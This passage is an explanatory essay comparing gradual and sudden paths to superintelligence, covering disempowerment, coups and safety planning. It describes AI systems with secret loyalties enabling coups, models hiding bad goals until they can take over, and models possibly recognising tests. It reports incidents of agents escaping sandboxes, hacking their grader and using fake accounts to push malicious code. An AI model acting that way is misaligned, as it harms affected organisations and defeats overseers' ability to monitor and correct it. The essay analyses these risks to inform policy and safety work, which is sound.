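Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include many feedback loops that make the problem worse, but hardly any in which people notice the harm and resist. People have often resisted disruptive technology. English textile workers known as Luddites smashed machinery in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise.

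Resistance could begin even before the technology arrives. People who expect superintelligence might act as if it were already arriving, just as customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and make it fail, whether or not it was in trouble. Jedlička calls the point at which such reactions become strong enough to redirect AI development the "social singularity", and notes that they might prevent the event people feared.

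Gradual technical progress could cause sudden political change. The sociologist Mark Granovetter, whose work Jedlička cites, illustrated how this can happen with an imaginary crowd of 100 people. One person will riot alone, another will join once one person is rioting, another once two are, and so on up to 99. Each new rioter brings in the next, so all 100 end up rioting. If the person who needed one companion had needed two, the riot would have stopped at a single person. A population can therefore look passive for years and then revolt after a tiny change in mood.

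The example also supports Kulveit and colleagues' fear of surveillance. If police can identify and detain the first rioter, they can stop the other 99 people from rioting.

Jedlička's critique works against the idea that people would lose power smoothly and in much the same way everywhere. Countries have different laws, welfare systems and habits of protest, and some would probably resist strongly. The critique is weaker against the underlying argument, because Kulveit and colleagues do describe a social mechanism: people lose bargaining power when others no longer need them. The Luddites fought back and lost, after the government sent in thousands of soldiers and Parliament made breaking the machines a capital crime. Hollywood's writers won limits on the use of AI by striking in 2023, when studios still needed them. Resistance is likely to work best early, while people can still withhold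 something that others need.

Jedlička accepts that governments might suppress a revolt and emerge stronger, and doesn't offer a model that predicts which outcome is more likely.

### What the job figures show so far

If AI is making people less necessary, employment is one of the first places to look. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) studied payroll records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026 and found no evidence of widespread job losses. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

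The 19% is a gap between two groups rather than a fall in employment. For example, if employment in the less exposed group had grown by 10%, employment in the exposed group would have fallen by about 11%.

According to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University, other researchers have found similar effects, beginning in 2022, on the hiring of young workers in exposed jobs in the United States and the United Kingdom.

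The American comparison rules out causes that affect all young workers equally, but not causes that happen to affect occupations exposed to AI more. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* covers several prominent studies that look for correlations between exposure and employment, and describes the field as being at a very early stage. The American gap is large enough to take seriously, but it is weak evidence of gradual disempowerment, because employers as a whole still need about as many people as before. A sustained fall in labour's share of national income would be much stronger evidence.

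Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to stop investing in human skills that they think AI will soon replace. A company that hires no beginners today will have fewer experienced employees in ten years, and may then depend on AI even for work that people could have learned to do well.

Politicians could also easily miss this pattern. The Great American AI Act, a draft law from June 2026, would require companies to disclose mass layoffs related to AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. These disclosures wouldn't cover people whom companies never hired.

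### Correction or habituation?

People might get used to slow losses, especially if each comes with a benefit. Kulveit and colleagues describe a future government that runs largely on AI, with less crime, less petty corruption and better public services. Few voters would campaign against such a government. Jedlička expects many people to defend the AI industry because they depend on it for their living, and some to become attached to AI companions. In one experiment that Jedlička cites, children formed strong bonds within days with robots that couldn't speak. But as the systems become more familiar, other people may resent them for limiting their freedom and become determined opponents.

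American politics in 2026 offers some evidence of correction. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported in September that Senators Hawley, a Republican, and Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing for a vote on their AI bill. A poll for the newsletter Transformer found that voters want the next president to support an AI slowdown, but that president won't take office until January 2029.

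However, politicians seem to be reacting mainly to alarming events. When three members of Congress published an outline of the SAFE AI Act in November, Representative Sara Jacobs pointed to AI models that had escaped from test environments and hacked other companies. Another sponsor cited recent incidents and experts' warnings. Nobody quoted in the announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), mentioned jobs. This is only one bill, but it suggests that a gradual ascent without dramatic accidents could be especially likely to produce habituation.

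### How a small group could seize power

Coups have always needed many participants. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to take over the government, but an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building and the coup collapsed within three days.

The fewer people a plot needs, the less likely it is to be exposed. Suppose each member has a 5% chance of exposing it, independently of the others. If the plot needs 200 people, the chance that nobody exposes it is about 1 in 28,500. With 20 people it is 36%, and with three it is 86%. Real conspirators influence one another, and people often join a coup because they expect it to succeed, so large plots have better odds than this, but a plot that needs only three people is still much harder to stop.

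*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could let a small group seize power even in established democracies. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey no one else, leaving no human soldiers to refuse an illegal order.

The leader of an AI company could instead give its systems a secret loyalty. Military robots with this loyalty might pass every security test and later carry out a coup for that leader. If AI systems helped build their successors, they could pass the loyalty on, so a few people who tampered with one model could influence many later ones.

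A few executives or officials could also keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan, persuade, hack and design weapons until they were strong enough to take over. A sudden leap would help most with this kind of takeover, because nobody outside the group would have comparable AI to detect or resist it.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose safeguards that would make a coup depend on many people again. Companies and governments would set rules against using AI to seize power and enforce them even against their own leaders. Outside experts would check models for secret loyalties. Several independent groups would have access to the most advanced systems, and armed forces would buy AI from more than one supplier so that no single company controlled all of it. The last safeguard works only if the suppliers develop their systems independently. If three companies trained their systems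 on the output of the same compromised model, all three systems might have inherited its loyalty.

### Does a gradual ascent prevent a coup?

A gradual path makes it harder for one group to keep a large advantage over others. If the second-best AI is only slightly worse than the best, then courts, journalists, opposition parties and rival companies can use systems that are nearly as good. This protection is incomplete, because an AI company's leaders may have unreleased models and far more computing power than anyone else.

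Gradual progress does much less to stop a government from replacing soldiers with loyal machines. The replacement is more visible because each purchase appears in a budget or a contract, but each purchase can also look like ordinary modernisation. Secret loyalties built into the machines would be invisible on either path. The extra time on a gradual path would help only if auditors used it to develop tests that could find them.

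Even if automation is gradual, a coup could still be sudden. Suppose an army automates a twentieth of its posts every year. For many years, a coup would still need the support of thousands of soldiers. Towards the end, it might need only a few dozen people, and then only whoever controlled the machines. By then, soldiers could no longer stop a coup by refusing to take part.

A sudden leap to superintelligence might be less decisive at first than it seems. A small group with a superintelligent adviser but no soldiers would still have to persuade, bribe, deceive or hack its way to power. Most of these methods involve people who might expose the plot, and building an army of robots takes time. The group would be much more dangerous if the country's army already consisted largely of machines it could take over.

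At any given level of automation, a leap is more dangerous than a gradual ascent because it could give one group abilities that nobody else could match. But the path to superintelligence may matter less than how many people a government still needs to enforce its orders. A rapid ascent is especially worrying because a group could gain a large technical lead while the government is hurrying to automate.

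### Can legislation keep up?

The US Congress has moved quickly on AI by its own standards. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan presented the draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026 (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026) and introduced its central part as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that seven weeks from draft to bill is fast for Congress on any subject. But in mid-September, Saxena (*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026) reported that none of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor.

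Six months after the first draft, Congress has three serious proposals for regulating the most advanced AI but no law. Any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January will have to start again.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act is the strongest, and would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before they are used internally or released. Testing before internal use matters for preventing coups, because a group planning one would have no reason to release its best model first.

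The June draft would have overridden some state laws for three years, but none of the three current proposals overrides stronger state laws. This change is another sign of political correction. Keeping those state laws also helps spread power, because a single federal decision couldn't remove every safeguard.

The SAFE AI Act also comes closest to letting a government choose between a gradual and a rapid path. It would allow the government's AI testing centre, CAISI, to require companies to set limits on how fast their models' abilities grow and to maintain meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Such a limit would be most useful against a rapid ascent, in which inspectors could see progress accelerate from one model to the next, and less useful against a leap that surprised even the company responsible.

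Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed, so if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would start in mid-2028. How much AI would change in the meantime depends on the pace of progress.

| Pace of AI progress | Progress in 18 months, in years at the old pace |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.5 |
| Twice as fast | 3 |
| Ten times as fast | 15 |

In Davidson's earlier model, AI needs about four years of progress at the old pace to go from automating a fifth of cognitive tasks to automating all of them. At twice that pace, the change would take about two years, and three-quarters of it would happen during the 18 months companies waited for the rules to start. On a gradual path, this delay would do harm but probably wouldn't be decisive. If a leap happened during the delay, only powers already in force would help.

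The Commerce Secretary would have the power to issue emergency orders almost immediately, but would first have to learn of the danger. If the evaluators were among the measures that started late, the Secretary might have to learn of it from the company itself, a whistleblower or an intelligence agency.

The executive branch can usually act faster than Congress. For instance, the White House's SI Force has given leading AI developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. But the people who can act fastest are also among those who might misuse AI to seize power. An emergency order that one official can issue within hours is useful against a sudden leap, but that official could also use it to stop a rival company while leaving an ally's AI running. Requiring a court or another branch of government to confirm the order within a few days would reduce this risk without delaying the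 first response.

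## How should safety plans differ for the two paths?

An emergency order can stop a dangerous AI system but can't make it safe. Developers mostly make AI systems safe the way engineers made aircraft safe, by finding out why something went wrong and fixing it. A gradual ascent gives them many chances to learn from failures in systems too weak to do lasting harm, whereas after a sudden leap, the first serious failure might come from a superintelligence.

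### Learning from failure or one attempt?

The computer scientist Boaz Barak makes the optimistic case in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, a response to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. AI's abilities have grown continuously so far, and Barak expects its responsibilities to do the same, from an intern's tasks to a manager's and beyond. Models that secretly pursued their own goals would have to hide this at every stage without slipping once, while still making mistakes at everything else. Barak thinks people would much more likely see a series of growing failures, so developers would have many chances to respond, even if they missed every one.

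Suppose ten generations of AI separate today's models from superintelligence, and each has a 20% chance of revealing hidden goals through a visible failure. If the chances are independent, the chance of getting no warning from any of the ten is 11%. If AI instead reaches superintelligence in a single generation, the chance of getting no warning is 80%.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that slow progress doesn't remove the hardest step. Developers can correct their mistakes only before AI becomes able to overpower humanity, but their methods have to keep working afterwards. In a passage that readers quoted under Barak's post, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine testing whether a co-worker called Bob would make a good dictator by first letting him play dictator of a town. The townspeople can still throw Bob out, so his good behaviour there is little evidence of what he would do with an army. Promoting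 him slowly doesn't solve this. In *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, they write that their concerns "do not depend on whether progress is fast or slow". *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a defence of their book, notes that the book's disaster scenario deliberately features AIs that can't improve themselves much.

A last, untested step remains on either path, but a new situation is dangerous only if it differs in a way that matters. As one reader pointed out, a machine built in America usually works in Australia. For AI, the difference that matters is a change in incentives. A model that aims to gain power but can't yet do so has a reason to behave well only until it can. A model without that aim behaves the same in both situations. Experience with weaker systems can therefore help developers learn which training methods produce harmless goals, but it is less useful for catching a model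 that is already pretending to have them.

Another reader described the case in which gradual progress would help least. Suppose that models with bad goals can hide them reliably above some level of ability, X, and could take over at a much higher level, Y. Developers could then study such models only below X, but their methods would have to work all the way up to Y. If a gradual ascent at the old pace takes three years to get from X to Y, progress at ten times that pace would leave researchers less than four months, and a leap might skip the interval entirely. Even with three years, researchers would see no obvious sign of the bad goals. They could use the time to develop better ways of reading a model's internal workings, but they might also mistake the lack of visible problems for success.

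The best answer on Barak's side is that X and Y are unlikely to be sharp thresholds. A savant system could be superhuman at hacking but bad at hiding its plans. A model with only a 10% chance of taking over might try anyway, because its developers will soon replace it with a model that has different goals. *Preparing for a Warning Shot* also argues that uneven abilities and a slower takeoff make early warnings more likely than people used to think. Barak doubts that one generation of models would hold back so that a later one could act, though holding back would be less surprising if the generations shared goals.

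Barak's argument also depends on superintelligence being a scaled-up version of current AI. If superintelligence needs a completely different approach, lessons from today's models might not apply to it, although Barak would then expect it to arrive later.

A gradual ascent probably lowers the risk a good deal without making it low. One commenter on *The Problem*, by Bensinger and colleagues, guessed that three years of work on nearly human-level AGI would cut the chance of a takeover to about a third. That would lower a 60% estimate to 20%, a huge improvement but still far more risk than people would accept from an aircraft. Lawfare's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists what happens before the first superhuman AI as one of three open questions the book doesn't settle.

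### How much progress slips through a test?

Suppose a developer needs three months to find a fault, fix it and check that the fix works. The last column of the table uses the gap between partial and full automation in Davidson's model, which is four years of progress at the old pace.

| Pace of AI progress | Old-pace progress during one cycle | Cycle needed to keep this to three months | Complete three-month cycles in four years of old-pace progress |
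|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3 months | 3 months | 16 |
| Twice as fast | 6 months | 6.5 weeks | 8 |
| Ten times as fast | 30 months | 9 days | 1 |

If progress runs at ten times the old pace, a developer will have built a model two and a half years more advanced by the time it finishes repairing the current one. A sudden leap has the same effect at any pace, because if one release brings eight years of progress, the developer cannot test anything in between.

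The tenfold case is a serious possibility. In *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, Chan, Winter, Barto and colleagues (2026) warn that AI which automates AI research could compress years of progress into months or less. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio helped write the paper, as did OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. According to Dong Jing's (2026) summary for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, the paper calculates that progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation, if the returns to research hold up. Progress that now takes a year would then take about five weeks.

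Finding a fault can alone take longer than three months. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic describes a January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that the company discovered only in August. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it. During a seven-month delay, AI would make progress that used to take 14 months if the pace had doubled, and almost six years if it were ten times as fast.

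AI can speed up some of this work. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, far more than people could have read. But outside experts still need time to check the result, and managers and governments need time to decide how to respond.

MacAskill and Moorhouse call this problem asymmetric acceleration. If technology advances ten times as fast while people think at the same speed, it is as if everyone were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. In another of their examples, the Cuban missile crisis runs at ten times the speed and lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed the government would have chosen a much riskier course if it had had only 24 hours to decide.

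### Smooth progress can outrun safeguards

A smooth curve can be as dangerous as a jump if safeguards improve more slowly than AI does. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, write the gap between them as

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

where C_AI is what AI can do that has serious consequences, and C_control is people's combined capacity to understand, monitor and interrupt it. The gap widens whenever the first grows faster than the second, with or without a leap. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that nobody has a common scale for the two, and that a widening gap isn't proof of danger, because safeguards may start with a comfortable margin.

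An invented scale shows how quickly such a margin can disappear. Suppose safeguards start 20 points ahead of what AI's abilities require.

| AI's gain per year | Safeguards' gain per year | Time until the margin is gone |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 6 points | 5 years |
| 20 points | 6 points | 17 months |
| 100 points | 6 points | 11 weeks |
| 100 points | 60 points | 6 months |

In the last row, AI and safeguards both advance ten times as fast as in the first, so the margin disappears in a tenth of the time. If safety work is already falling behind, speeding it up in proportion to AI is not enough.

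On this scale, an 80-point leap would use up the safety margin at once, however fast safeguards were improving. Planners for a gradual path can aim to improve safeguards as quickly as AI improves, but planning for a leap requires a large safety margin before anyone knows whether it will be needed, much as engineers build a bridge to hold several times its expected load.

### Did the warnings of 2026 work?

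AI developers had several serious warnings in 2026. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of OpenAI's internal agents reached the internet without authorisation in the Hugging Face incident. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes how the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the system grading them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet.

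Claude models also broke into real outside systems in four incidents. Their testers had told them they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported another case, in which it had deliberately provided internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says Claude Mythos 5 took actions beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. The model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

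Yudkowsky and Soares had little faith in such warnings. In *Will there be warning shots?*, written in 2025, they called humanity's response to earlier signs "a collective shrug". The response in 2026 was stronger. Stan reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after the Hugging Face incident. Amodei gave the incident and the recent acceleration as his two reasons for wanting to slow down. In November, Anthropic announced that it was delaying its next large training run by at least six weeks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company also moved more than 100 staff to safety work.

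It is less clear whether developers understood the warnings. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast AI with the Apollo 1 fire of 1967, which killed three astronauts. NASA's engineers traced the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaky cooling line, and six of the seven later missions that tried to land on the moon succeeded. By contrast, when an AI misbehaves, developers usually retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without knowing what caused it. In *Won’t there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, they argue that researchers without a mature theory of intelligence may not even know which signs to look for.

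Anthropic's own findings partly support them. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to weak operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both faults in the reports it publishes with new models, so it knew about the problem and released models that still had it. Its search through 481 million transcripts was thorough, but it established only how often the models had behaved this way, not what inside them caused it.

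Newer models behaved better in tests by Anthropic and AISI, but XenoSpectrum reports that the two organisations disagree about why. Better training may have fixed the fault, or the models may have recognised that they were being tested. If they did, the training has only made the fault harder to see, and level X may be closer than it looks.

*Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* counts a warning as successful only if it leads to effective action. By that standard, the 2026 incidents were partly successful warnings. They led Anthropic to tighten its security and made slowing down a respectable position inside AI companies, but nobody has shown that the models' underlying faults are gone. Warnings before a sudden leap in capability might be even less useful, since they would come from systems much weaker than the dangerous one.

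### What would a speed limit achieve?

Amodei called the six-week delay to pretraining "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and said that no incident prompted it (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Research continues during the delay, so the training run can use better methods when it starts.

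But Anthropic's main aim was to gain time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment before training it, not to postpone dangerous AI. If that work normally takes three months, six more weeks gives Anthropic 50% more time to do it for this model, even if the wider race hardly slows.

A waiting period acts more directly on recursive self-improvement. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes speed limits as one of five principles for legislation and suggests an initial wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland modelled what would happen if such a rule applied to every improvement.

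| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

Each wait delays research by less than its full length, because the previous model keeps working. If the new model would make research twice as fast, a 14-day wait delays the company by seven days. If it would make research only 20% faster, the delay is just over two days. These delays add up because the rule applies to one model after another.

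Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Häggström optimistically assumes that six more generations of Claude remain once self-improvement takes off, so the waits would total at most 84 days. The criticism of the length is fair, but a short wait lets the company find out whether the rule works in practice. Amodei also said the wait could get longer over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

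A bigger problem is deciding which models have to wait. Amodei's proposed law would cover models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company could avoid the rule by making ten improvements of 2 points each instead of one of 20. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord mentions limiting how much capability may rise per month. This would close the loophole, but regulators would need a measure of capability precise enough to enforce the limit, and Anthropic's trouble with its own acceleration threshold suggests that they don't have one. Lifland prefers to limit the computing power that companies may use for AI research, which is easier to measure than capability.

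None of these limits is designed for a leap. A company would discover that it had broken a monthly limit only after the leap had happened. A waiting period would still be useful, because it would give people two or three months to examine the new system before it could build a stronger successor. But people could still use the system for hacking or weapons research in the meantime, so rules about testing before internal use would matter more.

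People also disagree about how much time safety research needs. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI becomes critically capable could greatly reduce the risk. He thinks slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying 2023's models to understand dangerous AI would have been like studying bacteria to understand human psychology. He thinks today's models are similar enough to the dangerous ones to teach researchers a great deal. Lifland expects the work to take many years, which is longer than America's lead over China, so it would require an international agreement.

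### When AI helps capabilities more than safety

The extra time from a speed limit is more useful if AI can also help with safety research. But a savant system may speed up capabilities research more than safety research. As Patel argued, AI improves fastest at work that a computer can score, which includes much capabilities research. Safety research is often harder to score, because a model that hides its faults well gets the same result as one that has none.

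AI already does some safety research. Anthropic has run autonomous agents that propose and refine ideas on the open problem of how a weaker system can supervise a stronger one. But people chose that problem, and judging which problems and approaches deserve effort is a different skill. A company that relied on AI to choose its safety projects without good evidence that the AI's judgment was sound would be taking a large risk.

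Amdahl's law suggests how the imbalance could grow. Suppose AI does the measurable part of any research ten times as fast as people and doesn't help with the rest. If 90% of capability research is measurable but only half of safety research is, then in one year capability research would advance by 5.3 years of human work and safety research by 1.8.

Companies can reduce this gap by moving people to safety research. If Anthropic doubled the number of researchers doing the half of safety work that AI can't do, and they could divide that work evenly, safety research would become 3.3 times as fast instead of 1.8 times. Researchers can also turn vague problems into measurable ones, which AI can then work on.

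Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AI can do much for alignment research, because it will be either too weak to help or too intelligent to trust. Barak thinks this division is too strict. A savant system might do well at a well-defined safety task while people check its results and make the decisions that need judgment. On a gradual ascent, this arrangement could last for years. After a leap, people would have to decide very quickly whether to trust a superintelligence's advice on its own safety.

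### Which measures suit which path?

Chan and colleagues recommend measures to gain visibility into automated AI research, to steer and constrain it, and to prepare society for the results. Some of these measures require time to react, while others work only if they are in place beforehand.

| Measure | On a gradual or rapid ascent | In a sudden leap |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing reports of incidents | Helps every developer learn from each failure | Little use unless earlier failures resemble the new danger |
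| Auditors inside AI companies | Can track the pace and warn of acceleration | May be the first outsiders to know |
| Speed limits | Most useful when progress is rapid | Can delay the next step, but not the leap |
| Isolated research networks and tested ways to shut experiments down | Limit the damage from accidents | Essential, because there may be no time to build them |
| Emergency plans for cyberattacks, pandemics and loss of control | People can revise them after each incident | Useful if people have already written and practised them |

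Auditors, isolation and emergency plans are the best safety measures for someone who doesn't know whether superintelligence will arrive gradually or suddenly, because they help in both cases. Incident reports and speed limits are also worth having, but a safety plan that consisted only of these would fail if AI advanced suddenly.

MacAskill and Moorhouse apply similar reasoning to society as a whole. Agreements to share power, for example, are much easier to reach before anyone knows who will have it. They recommend spreading data centres and the chip industry across several democratic countries, and keeping access to advanced AI open to many groups. These steps take years, so they have to begin before a leap. They also suggest building AI tools for negotiation and decision-making early, and removing rules that needlessly stop governments from using AI, so that governments can speed up some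 of their own work when AI research accelerates.

Preparing for an acceleration can make sense even though it may never come. A government can build the means to slow AI development without committing to use them, and if it waits for certainty, it may not have time to build them. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. The policy institute IFP assessed their argument and found good evidence of rapid progress towards automation, but much less understanding of how far it would speed up AI or how dangerous that would be. It still concluded that some preparation was justified.

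Preparing for a leap can also make it harder to learn from a gradual ascent. If every model had been on a properly isolated network in 2026, none would have broken into a real company, and developers would have lacked some of their clearest evidence that models would do this. Isolation is still the right choice as models become more dangerous. But developers then need realistic imitations of the outside world where models can fail without causing harm, and the dispute between Anthropic and AISI shows how hard it is to know whether a model has mistaken an imitation for the real world.
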